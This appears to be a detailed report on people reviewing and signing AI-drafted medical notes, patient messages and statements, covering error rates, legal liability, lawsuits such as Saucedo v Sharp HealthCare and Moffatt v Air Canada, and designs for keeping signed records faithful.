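### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

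Professionals have training and a licence to protect, so they might be expected to do better than volunteers in a library. A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues is discouraging. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, they asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors:

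- a misspelled medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of four faulty AI drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

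If at least 13 doctors missed a given error and at most nine sent that draft unedited, then at least four edited the draft and left the error in. These doctors had read it closely enough to want to improve it. Perhaps they were adjusting the tone or adding a greeting, which can be done without checking whether the text is true.

Biro's team suspected complacency, which grows as a system becomes more reliable. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were fine, so the doctors had good reason to expect the next one to be fine. Serious errors are likely to be rarer than four in 18 in ordinary use, which would make it even harder to stay alert. These replies did not go to real patients, though, and some doctors might have taken more care if they had.

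The task also differs from signing a clinical note. The doctors had to recognise bad medical advice without having taken part in a conversation they could compare with the draft. A doctor who reviews a scribe's note was in the room, so she should find it easier to notice that the patient never mentioned diabetes than to work out from a parent's message that a child may have it.

Doctors in real clinics use fewer of these drafts than the simulation might suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the electronic logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other live pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. Far fewer errors reach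 patients when doctors discard most drafts, but this protection does not carry over to clinical notes, where scribes are popular because doctors keep the drafts.

Experience helps people notice errors, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced ones rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%. Reading an X-ray takes judgement, and a doctor may be harder to mislead about what a patient told her ten minutes ago. Still, a finished draft is also a kind of suggestion, and wrong suggestions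 misled radiologists who could evidently read most of these scans correctly.

### What doctors changed at Davis

Taylor and colleagues obtained the vendor's editing data for 960 notes from a live pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Doctors left 143 of the notes (14.9%) unedited. In the median note, they changed 9.0% of the words.

A doctor can read a note without editing it. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats the unedited notes as a sign that doctors are tempted to stop checking, which may be true of some. But when Davis doctors rated a sample of drafts, they found nothing wrong with 68%, so a careful doctor could leave far more than 15% unedited. The low share of unedited notes suggests that most doctors at least opened the note and changed something.

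If the unedited notes had errors as often as the rated sample did, about a third of them would contain at least one, and doctors would have signed roughly 5% of all notes with an error and no edits. The true figure is probably lower, since doctors are more likely to edit a draft when they see something wrong with it. But the estimate excludes errors in the notes that doctors did edit, and Biro's simulation suggests that people can work on a text and still leave a mistake in.

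The share of words changed is a poor measure of care. Restoring a missing "no" changes one word and can reverse the meaning of a note, while a doctor who dislikes the software's style might rewrite a third of the text and overlook a wrong dose. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% and family doctors 8.3%, although the specialists' drafts got perfect scores in the quality ratings. Preferences about style or format probably explain much of that difference. The editing figures cover only about an eighth of the pilot's notes, because technical problems prevented the vendor from supplying the rest.

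A hospital could learn more from these numbers by following each doctor over time. A doctor who used to change 10% of every note and now changes nothing may have come to trust the software too much, or the software may have improved. Listening to a few of her recordings would show which. Taylor's team recommends monitoring heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant.

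### Errors that survive into signed notes

Taylor's doctors counted errors in first drafts, not in the notes they later signed. To find out how many errors survive, researchers would need to compare signed notes with recordings, which the studies published in 2026 mostly don't do. In August, Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, were still asking for research that follows errors from the visit to the draft, the signed note, and the referrals and summaries that other people make from it. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, say one reason for the gap is that many scribes fall outside the rules for medical devices, so no regulator demands safety data and companies gain little by publishing it.

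The available substitutes are weak. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. But a doctor who missed an error when she signed may well miss it again, particularly if she now relies on the note to remember the visit. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* drew on Reddit posts, which nobody can verify. They can suggest how mistakes get into a medical record, but not how often.

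Clinicians catch some errors. Guo and colleagues found them correcting names, pronouns, drug names, how often to take a medicine, and which side of the body was affected. Some edits changed a past hospital admission to an emergency department visit. The study shows the corrections doctors made but not the errors they missed.

Better evidence that review works comes from speech recognition, an older technology. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review of notes produced this way cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If people who review AI drafts did as well, they would remove nearly nine in ten such errors.

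I

 doubt that they would, a sceptic could reply, because speech recognition tends to produce mistakes that look like mistakes. A stray word in the middle of a sentence makes a reader stop. Language models write fluent sentences, and *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, warns that a note that reads as if a clinician wrote it may discourage close scrutiny. It gives the example of software that turns a doctor's question into something the patient reported. "Any chest pain?" becomes "reports chest pain", which is a perfectly normal line in a medical note.

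At Davis, 5.3% of the rated drafts had an error that could cause serious harm. If doctors missed two-thirds of these, as in the message simulation, about one signed note in 28 would contain such an error. If they missed an eighth, as the speech-recognition figures imply, it would be about one in 150. Both estimates are guesses because the miss rates come from other tasks, but even the lower one would mean about 50 such notes in a two-month pilot of 7,545.

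### Omissions leave nothing to notice

An omission is harder to catch than a fabricated detail, because the signer has to think of something that isn't on the page. Sorin and Klang make this point about medical notes, using the example of a draft that leaves out breathlessness. The next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it. In the message simulation, only five of the 20 doctors corrected the reply that overlooked the child's possible ketoacidosis, even though they could read the parent's description of the symptoms.

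The voters spotted a missing vote more readily than a switched one, but a ballot has a fixed list of races, and Campbell and Byrne's screen highlighted the empty ones. Most records have no such list. When software drops a sentence from a narrative, there is no visible gap where it was.

Knowing what a note should contain partly protects doctors from missing errors. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none. Some of those words were probably about things nobody had said aloud, such as examination findings, but the doctors could still see that something was missing and add it.

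That habit works best for items that every note includes, such as allergies or a follow-up plan, and is less useful for an odd remark that matters only to this patient. Writing a note from scratch gives a doctor another chance to recall such remarks, because she has to review the visit and decide what was important. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that this work is part of clinical reasoning and ask what happens to it when software writes the note. A doctor who starts from a draft mostly thinks about what the software selected.

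Witnesses have even less to check a draft against, since few know what a statement should include. The witness to the road accident might find nothing false in a draft that left out her remark about the bang. To notice the omission, she would have to know that a lawyer will care about where she was looking.

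## Who is liable when the signed record is wrong

Suppose the witness to the road accident signs the AI's draft, and a court convicts the driver of speeding partly because of its false statement that she saw his car travelling at 40 mph. He could blame the witness, the police force whose officer gave her the draft, or the company whose software wrote it. The witness probably hasn't committed a crime, because criminal law mostly punishes people who sign a text they know to be false. Civil and professional rules are stricter, and some can make a signer liable just for failing to check the text.

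| Legal basis | State of mind required | A signer who did not read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury and similar offences | Knew the statement was false, or did not believe it | Rarely guilty |
| Contempt of court (England and Wales) | No honest belief that it was true | Disputed if she was reckless; not guilty if merely careless |
| US False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Liable if she ignored a serious risk of error |
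| Negligence | None, only a lack of reasonable care | Liable if she owed a duty of care and the error caused harm |
| Professional discipline | Depends on the rule, but carelessness can be enough | Often at risk |

### Perjury

Under US federal law, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating something material that she does not believe, on oath or in a written declaration made under penalty of perjury. English police statements are usually unsworn, but the Criminal Justice Act 1967 creates a similar offence for statements used in evidence.

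Someone who signs an AI draft without reading it normally assumes that it matches what she said. If it doesn't, a prosecutor charging her with perjury would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did not believe the statement. The prosecutor could argue that nobody can believe a sentence they have never seen. California's Penal Code gives this argument some support, because it treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a deliberate falsehood. But perjury in California must also be wilful, so an honest mistake is generally a defence. California has a separate offence for false police reports, which requires the officer to know that a statement is false and excludes anything the officer attributes to another person.

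Deliberately avoiding the text is riskier. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court explained that a person can count as knowing a fact if he believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. An officer who found made-up details in his last five drafts and signs the sixth unread to avoid finding more might meet that test, but an officer who doesn't read it just because he is tired would not. There appears to be no reported ruling on a perjury charge over an unread AI draft.

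### Contempt for a false statement of truth

A witness in an English civil case signs the words "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true", as the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 22* sets out. Under *The Civil Procedure (Amendment No. 3) Rules 2020*, anyone who makes a false statement in such a document, or causes someone to make one, "without an honest belief in its truth" can face proceedings for contempt of court. This rule fits a witness who signs without reading better than perjury does, because she is stating that she believes the facts, and she may have no belief about them.

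English judges have been inconsistent about whether recklessness is enough to make a signer guilty. The judgment in *Liverpool Victoria Insurance Company Ltd v Yavuz & Ors* quotes an earlier rule that the signer is guilty only if she knew the statement was false. Mondaq reports that the judge, Mr Justice Warby, thought this rule might be slightly too narrow, because a reckless signer may also lack an honest belief.

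The Court of Appeal's *Liverpool Victoria Insurance Co Ltd v Khan and others* (2019) gives guidance on sentencing people who make false statements "deliberately or recklessly". According to Devereux Chambers' *Court of Appeal guidelines case on sentencing for contempt of court*, Dr Zafar, a medical expert, reported that a man had recovered from whiplash within a week. A few days later, at the request of the man's solicitor, Dr Zafar changed the report to say that the symptoms were continuing and, as the solicitor suggested, would last another six to eight months. He received a suspended six-month prison sentence. The appeal judges accepted that a reckless expert is usually almost as culpable as one who lies. An expert who accepted an AI's prognosis with as little thought would be in a similar position.

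Thomas, Huckle and colleagues, however, write that the Court of Appeal has rejected "reckless falsity", and that an applicant needs a strong case that someone knowingly misled the court. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a person who does not care whether her statement is true can reasonably be called dishonest. Most people who skim an AI draft do care whether it is true but wrongly trust it, and that kind of carelessness is not contempt on either view.

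An opponent also can't start these proceedings without the court's permission, as Albion Chambers explains, which should keep out disputes over small mistakes. If a lawyer signs the statement of truth for a client, the court presumes he warned her of the consequences, though according to the *Yavuz* judgment she can bring evidence that he did not. That could matter to a client whose lawyer signed an AI-drafted claim she had never seen.

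### Negligence and professional discipline

Negligence does not depend on what the signer believed. A doctor owes her patient reasonable care. If she signs a note that wrongly says he has no allergies, and a colleague relies on it and prescribes penicillin that harms him, the patient can sue her. She might argue that the colleague should have asked the patient about allergies, or that competent doctors review AI drafts no more closely than she did. The second defence could become stronger as it becomes normal for doctors to skim AI drafts. English courts can reject a common medical practice if it has no logical basis, but they have not yet decided how carefully a reasonable doctor reads an AI draft.

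The convicted driver has no such claim against the witness. In England and the United States, people generally can't sue witnesses for damages over their evidence, however careless it was.

An American police officer who uses an AI-drafted account to obtain a search warrant has less protection. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a court must disregard a false statement in the officer's affidavit if he made it knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. If the rest of the affidavit doesn't justify the warrant, prosecutors can't use what the police found. A negligent mistake doesn't have this effect, so the officer's best defence is that he read the draft and missed the error.

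Professional regulators can act even when nobody has suffered harm. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them to take reasonable steps to check that the information they give is accurate. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court applied that standard to a company that had signed papers without properly checking its allegations, and held that good faith was no excuse. This is probably the closest American law comes to treating a signature as a promise that the signer has checked the facts.

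### False billing

A clinical note also supports a bill. The US False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and does not require an intent to defraud. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a clinic's own billing staff could bring a case.

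Not every invented detail makes a bill false. Some scribes have written up telephone calls as if the doctor had examined the patient. This may not affect the bill, because since 2021 American doctors have mostly set the fee for an office visit by the complexity of their decisions or the time they spent. An invented diagnosis could cost the government more, because under Medicare Advantage private insurers cover older people at public expense and receive more for patients with certain illnesses. One draft in the Davis pilot wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. If a doctor had signed it and the insurer had reported the diagnosis, the government might have overpaid.

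One missed error is unlikely to amount to reckless disregard. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant actually thought and believed, so a doctor who honestly took the note to be accurate has a good defence. A clinic that kept billing after seeing an audit full of invented diagnoses would not have that defence. Clinics must also report and repay known overpayments, generally within 60 days, so an innocent mistake can lead to liability if the clinic finds it and does nothing. No court appears to have applied the False Claims Act to a note drafted by an AI scribe.

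### True records that leave something out

If the AI had recorded the witness's estimate correctly, with its "maybe", and omitted only that she looked up when she heard the bang, everything in her statement would be true, but the driver would still have lost his best argument.

A signer is not guilty of perjury if her statement is literally true but leaves something out. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had had one for about six months, but did not mention that he had once had a personal account too. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means it to mislead. The Court said the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. That reasoning helps the signer more than the person her statement harms,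 because nobody asks about words they don't know are missing. An English statement of truth also covers only the facts stated, not whether they are complete.

An omission is more likely to be actionable when it makes the remaining words misleading. The Supreme Court applied this idea in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), which followed the death of a teenager treated at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic had billed for specific kinds of therapy without revealing that some of its staff lacked the required qualifications. The Court held that such half-truths can be false claims if the missing facts were material to payment. Many American courts also extend the *Franks* rule to facts that an officer recklessly left out of a warrant application. If an officer signs an AI draft that quotes an accuser but omits her later retraction, the officer could lose the evidence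 from the search.

A person may have a separate duty to include or disclose the missing fact. A doctor who fails to record a serious allergy can be negligent even if the rest of her note is accurate. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, including evidence held only by the police, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. If the witness's remark about the bang survives on a police recording, the driver could therefore win a new trial without proving that anybody was at fault, though that alone would not entitle him to damages.

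### Employers and police agencies

An injured patient will often sue the hospital rather than the doctor. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if they did nothing wrong themselves, and are more likely to be able to pay. A hospital might reply that the doctor was an independent contractor, as many American doctors are. It could still be negligent itself if it bought an AI scribe without testing it or scheduled patients so tightly that nobody had time to read the drafts.

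American cities have more protection. In a suit over constitutional rights, a city is not liable merely because it employed the officer. The claimant has to show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, or that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training. If a police chief let officers use AI for serious felonies after learning that it dropped the word "no", a claimant could use that decision as evidence. Ordinary carelessness in choosing software probably would not be enough.

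### Moffatt v Air Canada

Businesses also answer for misleading summaries that their software gives customers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the airline issuing his ticket, even after travelling. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

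In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and carelessly gave him wrong information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. He did not have to show that the airline intended to mislead him. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told him, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

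The same reasoning could apply to a landlord whose AI summary of a lease leaves out a fee, giving the tenant a claim for damages as well as the contract defences available to misled signers. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, which made the case easier to decide. The outcome might have been different if the chatbot had warned Moffatt to confirm its answer before he bought his ticket.

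### Saucedo v Sharp HealthCare

The lawsuit over recordings at Sharp HealthCare in San Diego also concerns a medical note that allegedly recorded consent the patient never gave. Jose Saucedo filed it as a proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025. The account given here is his, and Sharp has not answered it publicly.

De Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in July 2025, three months after Sharp began using Abridge, an AI scribe. Saucedo says he learned that the appointment had been recorded only when he read his medical notes, which stated that he had been advised of the recording and had consented. He denies both. He alleges that when he complained, the clinic apologised, admitted making the recording and told him that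 the file could remain on the vendor's servers for about a month.

His lawyers allege that Abridge inserted this wording automatically into patients' charts. If they are right, the false consent may have been a stock sentence rather than something a language model made up, and it could appear in thousands of notes. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, tells businesses in *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* to switch off any such default text and have a person confirm consent each time. Abridge publishes a script that doctors can use to ask permission, and Sisson reports that the company expects doctors to correct the draft before it enters the medical record.

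Saucedo's main claims are about privacy. He relies on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, and on the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. He also wants the court to order corrections to patients' records. His lawyers estimate that the class could exceed 100,000 people. The privacy act allows $5,000 per violation, so one unlawful recording of each patient would in theory cost Sharp $500 million.

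The false sentence matters to the case partly as evidence, since a hospital accused of recording without permission would normally point to a note saying that the patient agreed. But recording Saucedo without consent would be unlawful even if the note had not mentioned consent. A court could therefore rule entirely in his favour without deciding who is liable for a false line in a signed note. California can discipline a doctor who knowingly signs a medical document that misstates the facts, but a doctor who overlooked a stock sentence has the obvious defence of not having known it was there. The recording might have settled whether anyone asked Saucedo's permission, if the clinician had started it before asking.

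The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, and there appears to be no reported ruling on its merits. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) note in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* that a second California suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*, also alleges false consent entries.

### The suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare

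In April 2026, three patients sued two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over the same software. News reports often mention this case together with Saucedo's, but the allegations differ. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), written by the patients' lawyers, alleges that the health systems violated the two Californian privacy statutes, the federal Wiretap Act and the state's unfair competition law, and intruded into the patients' private affairs. The patients say that nobody clearly told them about the recording, but the complaint does not allege that any note contained a false consent or any other error.

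Saucedo is asking for corrected records, while the Sutter patients want the defendants to destroy any unlawfully obtained recordings that they don't need to provide their services.

The law firm Alston & Bird described the case early on as untested on the merits, and there appears to be no reported ruling since. The firm points out that complying with HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, may not be a complete defence, because other statutes have their own consent requirements. The federal claim looks weaker than the Californian ones because federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, and the doctor presumably did.

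Later suits mostly follow the same pattern. *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a complaint that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let Abridge use recordings to improve its products without proper consent. The hospital strongly disputes this. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) reports a Pennsylvania case based on that state's wiretapping law. Privacy statutes with fixed damages work well for class actions because every patient can claim the same sum without proving an injury. A patient harmed by a wrong dose in a note has to prove her own loss. This difference may be one reason courts have seen many cases about recording and few about accuracy.

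### Software vendors and their disclaimers

Abridge is not a defendant in the Sutter case. People have sued other vendors directly, but again mostly over recording. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) lists class actions against the makers of the AI note-takers Granola, Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a federal court in California let privacy claims proceed against a company that analysed customers' phone calls, partly because it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, as Farley and Saladrigas explain. But a court in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretapping claim against the phone company RingCentral, because transcribing and analysing calls with AI was part of its ordinary service.

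A claim that the software wrote something false would need another basis. The hospital could sue the vendor for breach of contract. An injured patient has no contract with the vendor, so she would have to show that the vendor was negligent or that its software was defective. The second claim falls under product liability law, which in some places requires no proof of fault. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. The European Union has decided that it does, in a new directive that covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive allows compensation for injury, but not for a purely financial loss or a wrongful conviction.

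The vendor's natural defence is that it supplied only a draft, which a professional promised to check, so the signer should be liable. This is less convincing if the vendor knows that users don't check. Vendors can measure this, and one gave the Davis researchers data showing that doctors had left about 15% of notes unedited. A court might find that a company with such figures should have foreseen that errors would reach the signed record. No court appears to have decided this for an AI scribe.

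Vendor contracts usually limit what the customer can recover. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) advises organisations to check who must pay for claims, and up to what amount, before they adopt an AI tool. But a contract between a hospital and a vendor does not normally bind the patient. The plaintiff in the Granola case makes a similar point about consent. She says she never used the software or accepted its terms, and alleges that someone else in her online meeting recorded her with it. English law also forbids businesses to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

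General warnings that AI makes mistakes can help a vendor defend against liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the summary and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the warnings and the journalist's own doubts meant that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact.

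A signature removes much of that protection for the person described. The signing doctor sees a warning beside the draft, but the next doctor sees a finished note with a colleague's name on it and has good reason to believe it. In a defamation claim over such a note, the vendor could argue that the signer published the false words. The signer would probably answer that she made the statement in good faith to someone who needed it, which is often a defence.

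### Correcting the record

Many people who find a false statement about themselves would rather have it corrected than sue. Under the HIPAA privacy rules, an American patient can ask a healthcare provider to amend her record. The provider has 60 days to respond, which it can extend once by 30 days, and it can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. If it refuses, she can write a statement of disagreement, which the provider must attach to the disputed entry and include when it discloses that entry to others. The rules do not let her sue over a refusal, though she can complain to the federal health department.

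This procedure works well for a wrong date of birth but less well for a disputed conversation, especially if the patient has no right to the recording, as Henry reports from Washington state. The patient's disagreement will at least be kept with the note, so that a later doctor reads both versions.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a stronger right to correction. A person can have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, and organisations must normally respond within a month. While the organisation checks a disputed fact, she can ask it to restrict its use of the data. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR lets her go to court and claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation.

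Police records fall under separate rules. Under the EU directive on police data, a witness's statement is accurate if she really made it, whether or not it is true. By that definition, "at 40 mph" is inaccurate even if the car was doing exactly 40, because the witness never gave the speed without qualification. The police could reply that she adopted the words when she signed them, and no court appears to have decided whether signing makes an AI's wording accurate. Even if she won, British police would not have to rewrite the statement, because when they need inaccurate data as evidence, the law requires them to keep it unchanged and restrict how they use it.

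## Which designs keep the signed record faithful

Correcting a signed statement is slow and sometimes impossible, so it is better to catch errors before anyone signs. A good design has to guarantee that the text a person signs is the text she saw, which engineers call integrity, and that it matches what she said or meant, which is fidelity. Digital signatures can secure integrity but not fidelity, since they would protect a false "at 40 mph" from tampering just as well as a true one.

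### The text shown and the text signed

A digital signature works on a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The signer's device combines the hash with a secret key that only she controls, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If someone later changes even a comma, the file produces a different hash and the check fails. *Elektronische Präsenzbeurkundung (ePb)* (2025), a circular from the German chamber of notaries (Bundesnotarkammer), warns notaries to put the register number on an electronic deed before they sign it, because adding it afterwards invalidates the signature.

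The signer also needs to know what is in the file, a principle engineers call "what you see is what you sign". Under *Annex II Requirements for Qualified Electronic Signature Creation Devices*, part of the European rules on electronic signatures, a device that makes the legally strongest kind of signature must not alter the data or prevent the signer from seeing it before signing, but it doesn't have to make the signer look at it.

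In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits in the file, only one way of displaying them. For example, a document that automatically shows today's date will look different tomorrow even if nobody changes the file.

*WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, describes how Estonians signed documents through their web browsers. The website gave the signer only a hash to approve, so a dishonest site could have sent her the hash of a document other than the one she meant to sign. The thesis calls this "blind signing" and proposes two ways to fix it.

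Someone who signs a contract after reading only an AI's summary breaks the principle even if all the software works, because the document she signed is not the one she read. A business could fix part of this by putting the summary in the same file as the contract, so that her signature covers both. The Bundesnotarkammer gives notaries similar advice about attachments, which the signature doesn't cover if they are in a separate file. The summary could still be wrong, but if the customer later claimed to have been misled, as Mrs Curtis did over her wedding dress, nobody could dispute what the summary contained.

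### Statements that nobody read back

The obvious way to keep a signed record faithful is to make the signer read it. US border officers had to follow such a rule when they took sworn statements from travellers without valid papers. The statement recorded the traveller's answers, and she had to read it, or have it read to her, before signing it and initialling every page. If she said she was afraid to go home, the regulations required the officer to refer her for an interview about asylum. Otherwise he could have her removed without a court hearing.

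For *Evaluation of Credible Fear Referral in Expedited Removal at Ports of Entry* (2005), Keller, Rasmussen and colleagues observed 404 interviews at seven airports and border crossings in 2004, some live and some on video. They were working for the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a government advisory body. Every statement had a signature, but only 28% of the travellers read the statement or had it read to them, and officers did not ask 16% to confirm that it was true. Without San Ysidro, a busy crossing on the Mexican border where interviews were short, the share who read or heard their statement rises to 46%.

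Some of the errors were serious. In 37 interviews, the officer never asked why the traveller had left home, yet 32 of the official files contained the question and an answer. When asked about fear, one person replied, "Falun Gong teaches me to help people", but the file contained only a "yes". Officers sent back 12 travellers who had told them they were afraid, and the files of seven did not mention fear. Several people who had read their statements told the researchers they had found mistakes.

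People made these errors without AI, and some may have been deliberate. The study is still relevant to AI drafts because the signature looked the same whether or not the traveller had read the page. A 2004 case, *Ramsameachire v. Ashcroft*, shows how that can mislead a court. The appeal judges held that a paraphrase is "inherently less reliable" than a verbatim account, but they trusted the statement in front of them, partly because the man had signed it, initialled each page and, according to the record, had a chance to correct it. *The Reliability of Airport Statements in Removal Proceedings*, a blog post that quotes the case, questions that trust and mentions an officer who told USCIRF's researchers that he read statements back only if the traveller asked.

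USCIRF's *CBP's Record Identifying Asylum Seekers*, which presents findings from 2016, reports that some officers were still not reading answers back. Agents in El Paso, Texas, who interviewed people by video, pasted in template text with the answers already filled in. They had to delete any answer that didn't fit, and USCIRF noticed that the prepared answers seemed to prompt leading questions. The stock consent that Jose Saucedo says he found in his medical notes would work the same way, since it stays in the notes unless someone removes it.

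According to USCIRF's *The Expedited Removal Process* (2025), a policy introduced in June 2024 suspended the questions and the sworn statement while it is in effect. Officers now refer only travellers who show fear without being asked. This removes the inaccurate record but leaves the traveller with no record.

### Reading aloud to a notary

German law requires a notary for important transactions such as house sales. The notary must have the whole record read aloud to the parties, who then approve and sign it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2020), the German parliament's research service, explain that the procedure should give people expert advice and ensure that what they declare matches what they want.

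Since 29 December 2025, German law has expressly allowed notaries to read from a screen, which some courts had previously rejected. The Bundesnotarkammer points out that notaries can now type in changes during the reading. Being able to do so may be the most useful part of the procedure for designers of AI draft reviews, because people correct more when correcting is easy. In the Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots*, 35 people voted both on a machine and on paper. Eleven of the 16 who made a mistake on the machine fixed it, compared with one of the 11 who made a mistake on paper.

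Listening, though, seems to be a poor way to find errors. In the 2007 experiment on altered witness statements, people caught far more changes when they read the text aloud themselves than when they listened to it. A German notary also explains the text and answers questions, so the parties may well do better than the listeners in that experiment. A police force that adopts the procedure should still have the witness read the statement aloud herself, if she can.

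Reading everything aloud also takes a long time, so people look for ways to avoid it. In large deals, the parties often put inventories and building specifications in a separate deed, declare that they know its contents, and waive the reading. A handbook quoted by the research service says this has some benefit, because the parties can concentrate on the main points. It also warns that a dispute may arise later if someone misunderstands the separate deed or doesn't study it properly. Even a full reading won't expose an omission unless a listener thinks of what is missing.

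### A compulsory declaration of review

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended a simpler safeguard in May 2026. The auditor wanted Supply Ontario to make vendors of AI scribes require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed the notes. OntarioMD, which advises the province's doctors on technology, had issued guidelines on reviewing the notes, but doctors did not have to confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with vendors on whether the requirement would be feasible in future purchases.

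A declaration takes a few seconds per note. It reminds the doctor that she is responsible and makes it harder for her to say later that she thought someone else had checked. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* suggests that formal expectations about review may stop small errors from growing into harmful ones, though its evidence comes from Reddit posts.

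Axon's Draft One already has such a declaration, but EFF found in 2025 that the activity log showed only that an officer had signed, not whether the officer had changed any of the text. Axon also told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

The Ontario audit contains a good argument against relying on declarations. All 20 approved scribe vendors declared that they had the necessary security documents, but 11 did not submit an independent audit report or certificate. The auditor criticised Supply Ontario for accepting vendors' word on security and privacy. A hospital that accepts a doctor's click as proof of review makes a similar mistake, unless it also compares some of her signed notes with the recordings.

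A more specific declaration, such as "I have checked the medicines, doses and allergies", might work better because the doctor would know what to check, although she could click on it just as quickly without checking.

### How many errors get through

The value of a review depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Doctors in the pilot at the University of California, Davis, reported a serious error in 5.3% of AI drafts. At that rate, a hospital that produces 1,000 drafts would have 53 with a serious error.

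| Share of faulty drafts that reviewers correct | Faulty notes signed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 42 |
| 60% | about 21 |
| 90% | about 5 |

These figures assume that reviewers don't introduce new errors. If doctors caught 90% of serious errors instead of 20%, the hospital would have about 37 fewer faulty notes. Halving the number of serious errors the software makes would prevent fewer faulty notes than that if doctors still caught only 20%.

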